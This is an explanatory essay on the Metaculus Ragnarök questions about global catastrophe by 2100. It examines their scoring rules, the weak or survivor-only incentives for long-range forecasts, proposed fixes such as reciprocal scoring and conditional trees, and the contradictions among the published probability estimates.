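# Criticisms of the Metaculus Ragnarök questions and of long-range catastrophe forecasting

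## What the Ragnarök questions ask and how Metaculus scores forecasts

The Ragnarök Question Series is a set of forecasting questions about global catastrophe, named after the end of the world in Norse myth. Tamay Besiroglu began it in October 2018 on Metaculus, a website where members of the public put probabilities on future events. The questions concern whether a catastrophe will kill a large part of humanity by 2100, what would cause it, and whether it would leave almost nobody alive. The series' estimates have drawn criticism, much of it from Metaculus forecasters.

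The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Anyone can sign up and enter a probability, and nobody stakes money, which is why Metaculus says in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it is not a prediction market. It says that yearly leaderboards, tournament prizes and medals, and the wish to be right help motivate its forecasters. Once an outcome is clear, administrators "resolve" the question by officially recording how it turned out, and forecasters receive their scores. Ragnarök is a question series rather than a tournament, and under Metaculus's rules a question series has a leaderboard but no prize pool or medals.

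### The questions

The headline question is Tamay Besiroglu's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018). The decrease must happen within five years or less, and the series defines a global catastrophe as an event of that size. With roughly 8 billion people alive, the threshold is a net loss of about 800 million. Besiroglu's *A Global Catastrophe This Century* puts that at at least 40 times the death toll of COVID-19, based on The Economist's estimates.

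Near extinction is a global catastrophe that also cuts the population by at least 95% within 25 years. From a population of 8 billion, that could leave as many as 400 million people. Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling* (2021) separately covers whether humanity would die out after falling to 400 million.

The questions on cause in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) are conditional on a catastrophe occurring. One is whether the catastrophe will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". Others cover nuclear war, biotechnology or bioengineered organisms, nanotechnology, and human-made climate change or geoengineering. Questions on natural pandemics and a catch-all for "other risks" came later.

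Each cause then has a follow-up question on whether a catastrophe of that kind, if it happens, will reduce the population by 95% or more. Metaculus opened the nuclear follow-up first, then the one on AI. It added the follow-up on "other risks" in 2021 and the one on natural pandemics only in 2024.

| Question | Opened | Scheduled resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 11 October 2018 | 2 January 2100 |
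| Cause: AI | 13 October 2018 | 31 January 2100 |
| Cause: climate change or geoengineering | 13 October 2018 | 1 June 2100 |
| Cause: "other risks" | 29 December 2021 | 16 June 2100 |
| Near extinction after a nuclear catastrophe | 22 November 2018 | 31 May 2101 |
| Near extinction after an AI catastrophe | 13 January 2019 | 15 June 2101 |
| Near extinction after an "other risk" catastrophe | 29 December 2021 | 31 December 2124 |
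| Near extinction after a natural pandemic | 3 April 2024 | 1 January 2100 |

These dates fit the definition of near extinction poorly. A catastrophe that starts in 2095 could take until 2120 to reduce the population by 95%, but the nuclear and AI follow-ups are due to resolve in 2101, and the natural-pandemic one on the first day of 2100. Of the follow-ups in the table, only the one on "other risks" allows the full 25 years. Metaculus says its listed resolution dates are often only approximate, so administrators could wait, but forecasters today have to guess whether they would.

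### From three answers to one probability

No question in the series asks directly how likely near extinction from a given cause is. The figure comes from multiplying three answers, as Metaculus explains on the results page for the series:

P(near extinction from cause X) = P(catastrophe) × P(X is the cause, given a catastrophe) × P(near extinction, given a catastrophe from X)

In an invented example, forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the chance that X causes it at 40%, and the chance that a catastrophe from X brings near extinction at 25%. Multiplying the first two gives an 8% chance of a catastrophe from X, and multiplying that by 25% gives a 2% chance of near extinction from X. An error in any one of the three answers changes the final figure by the same proportion. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the other two answers are right, the final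 figure should be 1%.

Besiroglu adds up the products to get a total across causes. If X comes out at 2% and a second cause, Y, at 1%, the sum is 3%. Adding is exact only if near extinction from X and from Y can never both happen, since otherwise the sum counts some futures twice. The total cannot be lower than 2%, the larger of the two, so the sum overstates it by at most one percentage point. If the two are independent, the total is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or 2.98%. Besiroglu found a similarly small gap between adding and assuming independence with the actual forecasts.

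Besiroglu also guesses that the plain sum is closer to the truth, because catastrophes probably make one another more likely. That looks backwards. If the chances of X and Y stay fixed at 2% and 1%, a positive correlation makes it more likely that both happen, and so less likely that at least one does. In the extreme case, where Y never happens without X, the total is just 2%. The mistake makes little difference to the totals, but it shows how easy it is to misjudge what linked probabilities imply.

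### Which questions ever get a score

Every question in the series except the headline one is conditional, and Metaculus can score a conditional question only if its condition comes true. Otherwise Metaculus annuls (cancels) the question, and nobody's score changes.

If no global catastrophe happens by 2100, the headline question resolves No and administrators annul all the rest. If a nuclear war causes the catastrophe, the question on whether AI caused it resolves No and produces scores, but administrators annul the follow-up on near extinction from AI. With the invented numbers above, there is an 80% chance that only the headline question produces scores, and an 8% chance that the follow-up on X produces any.

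Metaculus distinguishes between annulling a question and resolving it as Ambiguous, though neither produces scores. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, for instance because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them, because its wording did not cover the outcome or because it rested on a false assumption. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity and investigators never established whether the pathogen came from a laboratory, administrators might well resolve the biotechnology question as Ambiguous. They would annul it if a century passed without any catastrophe. Before April 2023, Metaculus used "Ambiguous" for both cases, and the word has that meaning in older comments on the series.

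### The scores

When Metaculus scores a question, it starts with the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 100% on that outcome scores 0, and any lower probability scores below 0.

Metaculus chose the log score because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a simpler rule that lacks the property, in which the score is the probability given to the correct outcome. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six, which has a true chance of about 17%. A forecaster who enters 17% averages 0.72 under this rule, but one who enters 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, 17% gives the best average of −0.45, compared with −0.54 for 5% and roughly −0.5 for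 30%.

The general argument takes two lines. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and enters p, the expected log score is

q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest when p equals q, the forecaster's true belief. Under the simpler rule, the expected payout is a straight line in p, so the best entry for any event less likely than not is 0%. The result for the log score assumes that the forecaster wants the highest expected score and will be alive to receive it.

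Because scores that never rise above zero confused people, Metaculus rescales them. For a yes-or-no question the Baseline score is

100 × (1 + log2 of the probability given to the outcome)

A forecast of 50% scores 0 whatever happens, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not, so someone who believes the probability is 80% can expect +28 from entering it. If they entered 90% instead, they would get +85 if the event happened and −232 if it did not, and their expected score would fall to +21.

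The Peer score compares forecasters with one another. It is the average difference between one person's log score and everybody else's, multiplied by 100. The Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so a forecaster gains only by doing better than the others. The formula remains proper, since nobody's entry changes the log scores of the rest. Here are both scores for three invented forecasters on a single question:

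| Forecast | Baseline if No | Baseline if Yes | Peer if No | Peer if Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +85 | −232 | +26 | −104 |
| 20% | +68 | −132 | +8 | 0 |
| 40% | +26 | −32 | −35 | +104 |

If the answer is No, all three forecasters get positive Baseline scores because each gave a probability below 50%, but the one at 40% gets a negative Peer score because the other two gave lower probabilities.

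Metaculus began using both scores in late 2023. When the series began, it awarded "points", which combined a comparison against a fixed baseline with a comparison against other users. Points were also proper, so the reasoning above applies to criticism written while they were in use.

### Eighty-one years of averaging

A user's final score is an average over the whole life of the question. A forecast stands until the user changes or withdraws it, and any time without a standing forecast counts as zero. The headline question opened on 11 October 2018 and closes on 1 January 2100, a little over 81 years later. If no catastrophe happened, a user who entered 10% on the first day and left it unchanged would get the full +85, while one who did so at the start of 2050 would get about +52.

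If a catastrophe resolves the headline question as Yes at the start of 2060, Metaculus counts the remaining 40 years as zeros, so a forecast of 10% held from the first day scores about −118 instead of −232. The zeros stop users from exploiting the fact that a question like this one can resolve early only as Yes. If the average stopped at resolution, a user could forecast nearly 100% at the beginning, score very well if disaster struck at once, and lower the forecast later if it did not. With the zeros included, each day carries the same weight however long the question lasts, so users get their best expected score by reporting what they believe every day.

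Metaculus now limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the Baseline score between −897 and +99.9. In 2020 the limits were 1% and 99%, which would have capped the worst score at −564 under today's formula. Such limits hardly matter for elections, but someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 0.01% had to overstate it a hundredfold in 2020 and has to overstate it tenfold now. The chain of questions partly avoids this problem, since answers of 10%, 10% and 1% multiply to 0.01%.

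### Two versions of the crowd's answer

The number on a question's page is the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Metaculus orders the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and weights the nth in proportion to e^√n. With 400 forecasts, the newest 26 or so carry half of the total weight. A small number of new or updated forecasts can therefore move the published figure even when hundreds of people have answered the question and everyone else stands by what they entered years ago.

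Until November 2024 Metaculus also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with a good past record and, as *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* describes it, "extremised" the result, pushing it towards 0% or 100%. It was barely better than the plain median on questions that resolved in 2021. Metaculus reports Brier scores, which measure error, of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the median. Besiroglu used the Metaculus Prediction for the essay's estimates of catastrophe and near extinction. Those estimates may therefore differ from the percentages on the question pages because the forecasts were combined differently, as well as because of any change of opinion in between.

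Critics of the Ragnarök questions argue that the rewards come too late or too rarely to give anyone a reason to answer carefully. They also point out that the answers, when multiplied and added up, contradict one another and the answers to similar questions elsewhere on Metaculus. They doubt the forecasters because they chose to take part and earned their track records on events a few months or years away.

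## Rewards that arrive in 2100 or never

About 1,700 people have forecast on jzima's Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), and the Community Prediction is 1%. One user commented, partly as a joke, that the best strategy is to enter the lowest probability the site allows, because the forecaster will get almost the maximum score if humanity survives to 2100 and nobody will care about the result if it doesn't.

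Other forecasters worried that people were following the advice. In 2020 one of the site's most active users complained that forecasters had no incentive to do well on questions about existential risk and got terrible feedback on them. This user hoped that those who talked about betting low were joking. Another very active user thought that several of them meant it and cared more about feeling smart for gaming the system than about the consequences of a bad forecast.

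The joke is about a reason to give a false answer. The broader complaint about incentives and feedback is that even forecasters with nothing to gain by lying may have no reason to spend an afternoon on the question.

### Scores that only survivors collect

Suppose a forecaster believes extinction by 2100 has a 5% chance. The table compares the Baseline scores, without averaging over time, for an honest forecast and the lowest forecast Metaculus now accepts.

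| Forecast | Score if humanity survives | Score if it dies out | Expected score, both outcomes | Expected score, survival only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +93 | −332 | +71 | +88 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 | +50 | +95 |

If both outcomes count, the honest forecast has an expected score 21 points higher than the false one, but if the forecaster ignores the score they would get after extinction, the false forecast comes out about 7 points ahead. In the second case the log score is no longer proper, because the only term left in the expected score is (1 − q) × ln(1 − p), where q is the forecaster's belief and p is the forecast. This term falls as p rises, so the best forecast is the lowest one available, whatever the forecaster believes.

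Most of the catastrophes in the Ragnarök series would leave people alive to do the scoring, so the effect depends on how many. Let s be the forecaster's chance of being around to receive a score if the event happens, divided by the same chance if it does not. The expected log score is then

q × s × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

and it is highest at

p = qs / (qs + 1 − q)

When s is 1, the best entry is the true belief q. When s is 0, it is zero.

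The headline question, on a 10% fall in population, stands at 35% in the list of similar questions beside jzima's. A catastrophe that just reaches the threshold leaves nine in ten people alive, so s, the chance that a forecaster can still be rewarded afterwards, is about 0.9. Someone who believes 35% then does best by entering 33%, which is a small distortion. If Metaculus itself survived only half of such catastrophes, s would fall to 0.45 and the best entry to about 20%.

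The follow-up on whether an AI catastrophe would bring near extinction is much more exposed. At most 5% of people survive near extinction, compared with up to 90% after a smaller catastrophe, which could put s as low as 0.06. A forecaster who believes the probability is 45% would then do best by entering about 4%. Yet the median among 241 forecasters on Metaculus is 45%, with the middle half of forecasts between 13% and 86%. If most forecasters were trying to maximize the points they would have if they survived, their forecasts would cluster near zero. The 1% on the extinction question is harder to interpret, since people who think extinction very unlikely and people who are gaming the score enter much the same number.

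Annulment also removes most of the reward on conditional questions such as the AI follow-up. The question on AI as the cause is listed at 27% beside lbiii's 2024 question on extinction from AI. Multiplying 35% by 27% gives about 9%, so the follow-up has roughly a one in ten chance of being scored. If an hour of research would add 20 points to a forecaster's score on a question certain to be scored, it adds about 2 points on average here. Annulment shrinks the reward for every forecast by the same factor, so it doesn't favour false answers, but it gives forecasters little reason to look for better ones.

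### What a score in 2100 is worth

One user replied to the low-forecast argument that points in 2100 are worth almost nothing to anyone, so even the slightest concern for accuracy should outweigh them. Another participant roughly estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100, a 1% chance that a given user is alive, and a 15% chance that a living user still cares, which multiply to about 1 in 10,000. At those odds, the 7 points gained by entering 0.1% instead of 5% are worth less than a thousandth of a point today. Someone else thought users were more likely to be alive than that. But even if the points had a 1 in 100 chance of mattering, the gain would be worth only 0.07 points.

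I think this is a good answer to the joke, though its author conceded that the problem may be real for questions with shorter horizons.

 

Rewards on shorter-term questions arrive sooner but are usually smaller. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction in the next five years is 1% but enters 0.1% gains just 1.3 points if only survivors can collect them. The same user hesitated to discuss the strategy in public, for fear of spreading it or weakening the norm of honest forecasting.

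If points in 2100 are too distant to motivate lying, they are also too distant to motivate careful work. Metaculus' rankings don't offer an earlier reward. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site ranks accuracy over periods of "1, 2, 5, 10… years", and each question counts toward only the shortest period that contains it. The question must open after the period starts, be scheduled to close before it ends (with three days' grace), and resolve within 100 days of its end. The headline question stays open for about 81 years, so it cannot count toward any shorter period. Metaculus does not say how long the longest period is. If one lasts a century, the question can count toward a medal, but nobody will receive it before 2100. An early catastrophe wouldn't bring the medal forward, because a question that closes early stays in its original period.

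Metaculus awards medals for question writing every year, based partly on how many people forecast on a writer's questions that year, and it notes that one good long-term question can contribute to many medals. Someone who writes a question about 2100 can therefore earn credit every year from people's forecasts, while the forecasters earn nothing for them.

Forecasters who spend time on the Ragnarök questions also have less time for questions that are scored sooner. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) wrote that Metaculus' old points system strongly rewarded volume. Drawing on one author's experience as a top-50 forecaster, they estimated that a new user could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median without any thought. They added that people who copy the median rarely update, which makes the crowd's forecast slow to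 respond to news.

Traders in a real-money market can profit from a long-range forecast before the final date, but only if evidence arrives gradually over the decades. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in *Mantic Monday* (2021). A trader pays 50 cents for a share that pays out if the world warms by at least 2 degrees between 2021 and 2121. After ten years of rapid warming, the price reaches 80 cents and the trader sells. But most of the evidence about who will win the 2100 presidential election will arrive in 2099, so a trader with a good model today has little chance to profit before then.

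Catastrophes probably fall between these cases. Evidence about AI accumulates as the technology develops, but a nuclear war could start within days of a crisis nobody foresaw. Metaculus forecasters have no shares to sell in either case.

Long waits also make money a weak incentive. Alexander supposes that a market invests the stakes in an index fund growing at 5% a year, which multiplies them by 131 over a century. A trader who corrects a 5% error in the market's price would end up with 138 times the original stake, while one who finds stocks that grow at 6% a year would end up with 339 times. Alexander is more hopeful about finding out who forecasts well at short range and asking them about the long term for a flat fee. This approach assumes that their skill carries over.

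### Forecasting the next forecast

Another way to shorten the wait is to ask what forecasters will say in five years. If today's forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, they may expect new evidence to move the figure to 30% or 10%, but the average of possible future forecasts should still be 20%. Anyone who expected the average to be 25% would already have reason to believe 25%. A question about the forecast in five years should therefore elicit much the same belief as a question about 2100, and it can be scored after five years.

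In *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), Alexander extends this into a chain of forecasts. People in 2095 forecast the actual answer, people in 2090 forecast the 2095 figure, and so on back to the present. Fifteen five-year links would cover 2025 to 2100. Each group only needs to trust that the platform will last until its own payout. Alexander also suggests letting people bet on ranges, such as 50–55%, so that someone who knows the true figure is 52% rather than 50% can earn more than a 4% return over five years.

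A chain of forecasts, each scored against the next, works poorly for extinction because the next forecast exists only if humanity survives to make it. Suppose the chance of extinction by 2100 is 5%, including a 1% chance in the next five years. If humanity survives those five years, the remaining risk is 4 in 99, or about 4%. The chain therefore omits the risk of extinction between one forecast and the next. Organisers would have to ask about that risk separately, and that shorter-term question could also reward forecasters only if they survived.

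Shared errors also pass down the chain, because only the group that answers in 2095 is scored against what actually happens. If forecasters in 2030 will underestimate a risk, people today earn the best score by predicting that underestimate.

Since November 2018, Metaculus has had one question of roughly this kind, which asks whether the site will still predict that AI poses a global catastrophic risk by 2040 (Metaculus, 2018). 145 forecasters put the chance at 85%. Even this question takes more than 21 years to resolve. Forecasters can also influence the outcome, since a user who has answered Yes can raise their own forecasts of AI risk. A Yes in 2040 would show that Metaculus users were still worried, but not whether they had good reason to be.

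### Paying people to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reward that can arrive within days. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into separate groups, and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. If forecasters all expect one another to aim for accuracy, their best way to predict that median is to aim for accuracy too. The payment doesn't depend on whether humanity survives, which removes the incentive to forecast low.

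A small example in the paper shows that other outcomes are possible. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could agree on 500 million after serious modelling, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero after no work. Nobody gains by being the only one to change. But 500 million is the only stable answer if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the game always does careful research, and everyone expects such research to lead to the same number.

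The paper also gives a more general model, in which the forecaster's payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is the forecast, θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of effort. α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects the truth to be and what they expect the others to say. If everybody's information is unbiased, both expectations equal the forecaster's own estimate, so the forecaster reports that estimate. A larger prize leads to more research and a more precise estimate.

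That is a strong assumption for existential risk. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 10% but the available evidence and arguments point towards 2%, both groups will forecast about 2% and collect their prizes. A larger prize would bring their forecasts closer together without correcting the error.

Karger and colleagues discuss four other ways the method could go wrong: forecasters may expect their peers to be biased, withhold private information, put in little effort, or collude. To discourage withholding, they recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster who has found it can expect to score better by using it. To guard against collusion, they suggest anonymous membership and more than two teams.

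Karger and colleagues tested the method in a June 2021 experiment with 1,284 online participants. Each answered ten questions about figures such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather on 30 June, less than four weeks away. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 bonuses based on accuracy. Another competed for the same bonuses based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), and a control group entered a random draw.

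On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for the group that predicted the expert panel's answers, and −0.34 for the control group. The first two did not differ significantly. On a secondary measure that used each person's full range of estimates, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than having people predict the panel (−0.61 against −0.51). The experiment shows that rewarding people for predicting experts can motivate them about as well as rewarding accuracy when good information is available, but it cannot show that the experts are right about events 75 years away.

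The researchers also had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimate how COVID-19 policies would affect deaths, and the teams gave similar answers. Alexander was excited by the method but not very impressed that the forecasts resembled published research, since forecasters could match it by finding the best paper and repeating its results.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed pairing every distant question with one about another team's forecast, so that people would get some feedback almost at once. They acknowledged that teams might agree because they shared misconceptions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and subject experts about catastrophes up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the participants who best predicted others'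 views gave lower estimates of risk. Their skill at predicting others' views does not show that they understood the risks better.

### Using nearer events as indicators

Forecasters can instead answer questions that resolve within a few years and are relevant to the distant one. It is hard to find events that would change anyone's mind. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events that would substantially change that estimate. The researchers used the interviews to write 75 questions with precise resolution rules.

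Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their extinction forecast if it did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", the average amount its answer would change a person's belief. For a forecaster who puts extinction at 2%, an event with a 10% chance might raise that to 11% if it happened and lower it to 1% if it did not, an average change of 1.8 percentage points. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance that would raise the forecast to 50% produces an average change of only about 0.1 points.

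McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, theirs were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The popular questions were a weak benchmark because the platforms had not chosen them to be informative about extinction.

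The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and draw an ineffective response. Learning the answer would remove, on average, only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The best of the platforms' questions would remove 0.3%. These figures come from eight people, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute.

Questions that link near-term events to extinction also measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should. A forecast of an event in 2030 can be scored, but the link between the event and extinction still rests on judgment. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters revise their views as they said they would. That would test how well forecasters predict their own revisions, but it would leave the extinction forecast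 unscored.

Researchers can check forecasts for logical consistency without waiting for the outcome, and AI researchers already do this with language models' long-term predictions. A person who gives human extinction a higher probability than a population fall of at least 10% has made a mistake. But someone who enters 0.1% for both passes the test, even if both numbers are far too low.

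## Why the answers contradict one another

Nobody has to wait until 2100 to find out whether Metaculus' answers agree with one another. Michael Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, wanted a forecast of existential risk to adopt as readily as one of the site's election forecasts. In July 2025 Dickens compared three answers:

- Human extinction before 2100 had a 0.3% chance.
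- The Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance of losing more than 95% of the population by 2100 according to the Community Prediction, or 3.66% according to the Metaculus Prediction.
- The existential risk from artificial general intelligence ranged from 9.3% to 50%, depending on when the technology arrives.

Dickens thought that the AI figures might fit the Ragnarök ones, but could not fit a 0.3% chance of extinction.

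A reader replied that extinction and a 95% population loss are different events. By then the extinction question stood at 0.5%, and multiplying two other Metaculus answers gave a 3.5% chance of a 95% loss. Someone could believe both figures if they thought one in seven such losses would end in extinction. The reader did not hold that view but saw no contradiction in it.

Metaculus has a question on almost exactly this step, about extinction within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million. In October 2025 its 44 forecasters put the chance at 22%, according to the list beside jzima's extinction question. Multiplying 3.5% by 22% gives 0.8%, close to the extinction question's forecast of 1% at the time. The reply therefore works well for the 3.5% figure but not for the 12.16%, which would imply a 2.7% chance of extinction, nine times what Dickens found on the site.

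A harder case is lbiii's question on whether AI will cut the population below 5,000 before 2100. Its 76 forecasters give this a 2% chance, twice the figure for extinction from any cause. For both forecasts to be right, a few people would have to survive until 2100 in at least half the cases where AI cuts the population that far, and in more than half if anything else could also cause extinction. Rounding may account for some of the gap.

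### Seven causes that add up to more than 100%

In an unsigned spreadsheet of the seven cause questions, the answers add up to 132%, including 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war and 27% for biotechnology. More recent answers, mostly from 2025, add up to about 115%. The table combines them with the follow-up questions on near extinction, using figures from Metaculus' questions on nanotechnology, nuclear war, biotechnology and "other risks", and from the pages linked to them.

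| Cause | Chance it causes the catastrophe (forecasters) | Chance of near extinction if it does (forecasters) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28% (434) | 30% (304) | 8.4% |
| Biotechnology | 23% (222) | 8% (161) | 1.8% |
| Nuclear war | 22% (272) | 5% (196) | 1.1% |
| "Other risks" | 20.6% (33) | 23.9% (34) | 4.9% |
| Climate or geoengineering | 10% (283) | 1% (194) | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% (77) | 1% (18) | 0.1% |
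| Nanotechnology | 2% (183) | 48% (83) | 1.0% |
| Total | 115% | | 17% |

The answers to the seven cause questions should add up to more than 100% if administrators would resolve two of them as Yes when two catastrophes occur. A commenter on Besiroglu's estimates pointed out that humanity could suffer a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and a bioengineered one in 2060. Otherwise the total should be exactly 100%, because "other risks" is a catch-all and every catastrophe should fall under one of the seven headings.

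The headline question can be used to work out how much more. Multiplying each cause's share by the 35% chance of a catastrophe gives 9.8% for AI, 7.7% for nuclear war and so on. If the causes are independent, there is a 66% chance that none of the seven strikes and a 34% chance that at least one does. That almost matches the headline figure, so 115% is about what consistent forecasters would give if they expected every catastrophe to count. The spreadsheet's 132% would imply 38%, which is too high but not absurd. If only one catastrophe counts, both totals are wrong. The questions' titles refer to "a global catastrophe", which could mean only one or any that occurs.

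The last column is harder to defend. It implies that a global catastrophe has a 17% chance of causing near extinction, but Metaculus also asks for this probability directly, without mentioning causes. The list beside Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020) gives an answer of 10% from 43 forecasters. If the chance of a catastrophe is 35%, the chance of near extinction by 2100 is 6.1% when calculated from the separate causes and 3.5% when calculated from the direct answer. Scaling down the probabilities of the causes so that they add up to 100% only reduces the 17% to 15%. More than a quarter of the total comes from "other risks", for which each question has fewer than 40 forecasters.

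### An AI estimate that fell by more than half in a year

People quote the AI estimate more than any other in the series, and it depends heavily on when they look it up. The older figures here come from Metaculus' October 2024 follow-up on AI, and the newer ones are from late 2025.

| | October 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 30% | 35% |
| AI is the cause, given a catastrophe | 37% | 28% |
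| Near extinction, given an AI catastrophe | 68% | 30% |
| Near extinction from AI | 7.5% | 2.9% |

A newer answer to Metaculus' question on AI as the cause, 25% from 468 forecasters, would lower the result to 2.6%.

Most of the fall comes from the question on near extinction. The forecast was 68% when the question had 226 forecasters and 45% when it had 241. By August 2025 it had fallen to 22%, according to the list beside Besiroglu's headline question, and in late October it was back up to 30%, with 304 forecasters.

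This could have happened without anyone changing their mind. The Community Prediction gives recent forecasts much more weight, so if the original 226 people had not updated their forecasts, the 78 newcomers would carry about 92% of the weight. The two figures could easily be the opinions of two different groups, taken a year apart. Quoting the product without a date leaves out the fact that it changed by a factor of two and a half over that year.

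### Old totals beside new tables

Some contradictions are ordinary editing errors. In June 2022 and September 2023, Besiroglu updated the table of Metaculus predictions in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2021). The bottom row below is a new calculation that assumes the causes are independent.

| Cause | Catastrophe, 2022 | Catastrophe, 2023 | Near extinction, 2022 | Near extinction, 2023 |
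|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 6.16% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.86% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology | 2.21% | 1.52% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| "Other risks" | 1.36% | 1.52% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.51% | 0.62% | n/a | n/a |
| Climate or geoengineering | 0.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.17% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9.3% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |

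The text under the 2023 table still gives a 17% chance of catastrophe and a 1.9% chance of near extinction. The 1.9% figure matches the 2022 table, but the 17% figure matches neither table and presumably dates from an earlier version. The text also lists nuclear war and bioengineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a catastrophe, although AI ranks first in both tables.

Besiroglu's essay for Metaculus puts the probability of a catastrophe at 18% and of near extinction at 3.7%, with AI responsible for 70% of the near-extinction risk. AI's share is 93% in the 2023 table and 48% in the late-2025 Community Predictions.

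The two ways of combining forecasts can also give very different results. The 2023 table lists the probability of a climate catastrophe as 0.00%, which means less than 0.005%. In autumn 2024 the Community Predictions were 30% for a catastrophe and 5% for climate being the cause if one occurred. Multiplied together, these give 1.5%, which is at least 300 times as high. The Metaculus Prediction pushed forecasts towards the extremes, which may explain part of the difference, but the table may also contain an error.

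The table also gives some reason to doubt Dickens's comparison. Its combined chance of a catastrophe is 12.16%, and its near-extinction column adds up to 3.66%. Dickens gives exactly these numbers, but as two estimates of near extinction. If they came from the table, the 12.16% is the chance of losing a tenth of humanity and doesn't contradict the 3.66%. The match could also be a coincidence, since the Community Predictions from autumn 2024 imply a chance of near extinction of about 10%. Either way, the 12.16% was out of date by the time Dickens published it, since the answers from August 2025 imply roughly 5%.

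### Different people answer each question

In May 2021 a reader noticed that the individual risks on Besiroglu's list added up to about 14%, apparently the same as the Metaculus Prediction for a catastrophe of any kind, and asked whether forecasters saw little danger from other causes. Another user advised against concluding much from the match, because different people forecast on each question.

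A Metaculus employee agreed, and added that the headline figure was above 14%. The employee also said that Metaculus had not presented the headline question as the sum of the others plus a remainder for unnamed causes. That is a fair defence of the forecasters, who had no reason to make their answers consistent, but a weaker defence of anyone who uses the products, including Metaculus itself.

The groups of people answering these questions overlap little. About 1,800 people have answered the extinction question, where the forecast is 1%, and 413 have answered the headline question, where it is 35%. At least three-quarters of the extinction forecasters have therefore never answered the headline question. Only 18 people have forecast whether a natural pandemic would cause near extinction.

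Separate crowds can contradict each other even when each forecaster is consistent. Suppose half of all forecasters attribute 80% of the risk to cause X and 20% to cause Y, and the other half believe the reverse. If people only answer the question about the cause that worries them more, the forecasts for X and Y will both be 80%, for a total of 160%.

### What medians do to consistent answers

Getting the same people to answer everything would not be enough, because medians need not add up. Here three forecasters each divide 100% among three causes:

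| | Cause X | Cause Y | Cause Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Forecaster B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Forecaster C | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150% |

The medians can also add up to less than 100%. If each forecaster gives 80% to a different cause and 10% to the other two, all the medians are 10% and the total is 30%. Averages don't have this problem, and in both examples they add up to 100%.

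Using averages instead of medians would still leave the Ragnarök total above 100%, though, which is too high unless forecasters expect more than one catastrophe to count. Around autumn 2024, the average answers were 40.2% for AI, 29.4% for biotechnology and 18.5% for climate, which add up to 88%. The median for nuclear war was 27%, so at least half the forecasts were that high and the average must have been at least 13.5%. That brings the total above 100%, and the same reasoning for the remaining three causes raises it to at least about 117%.

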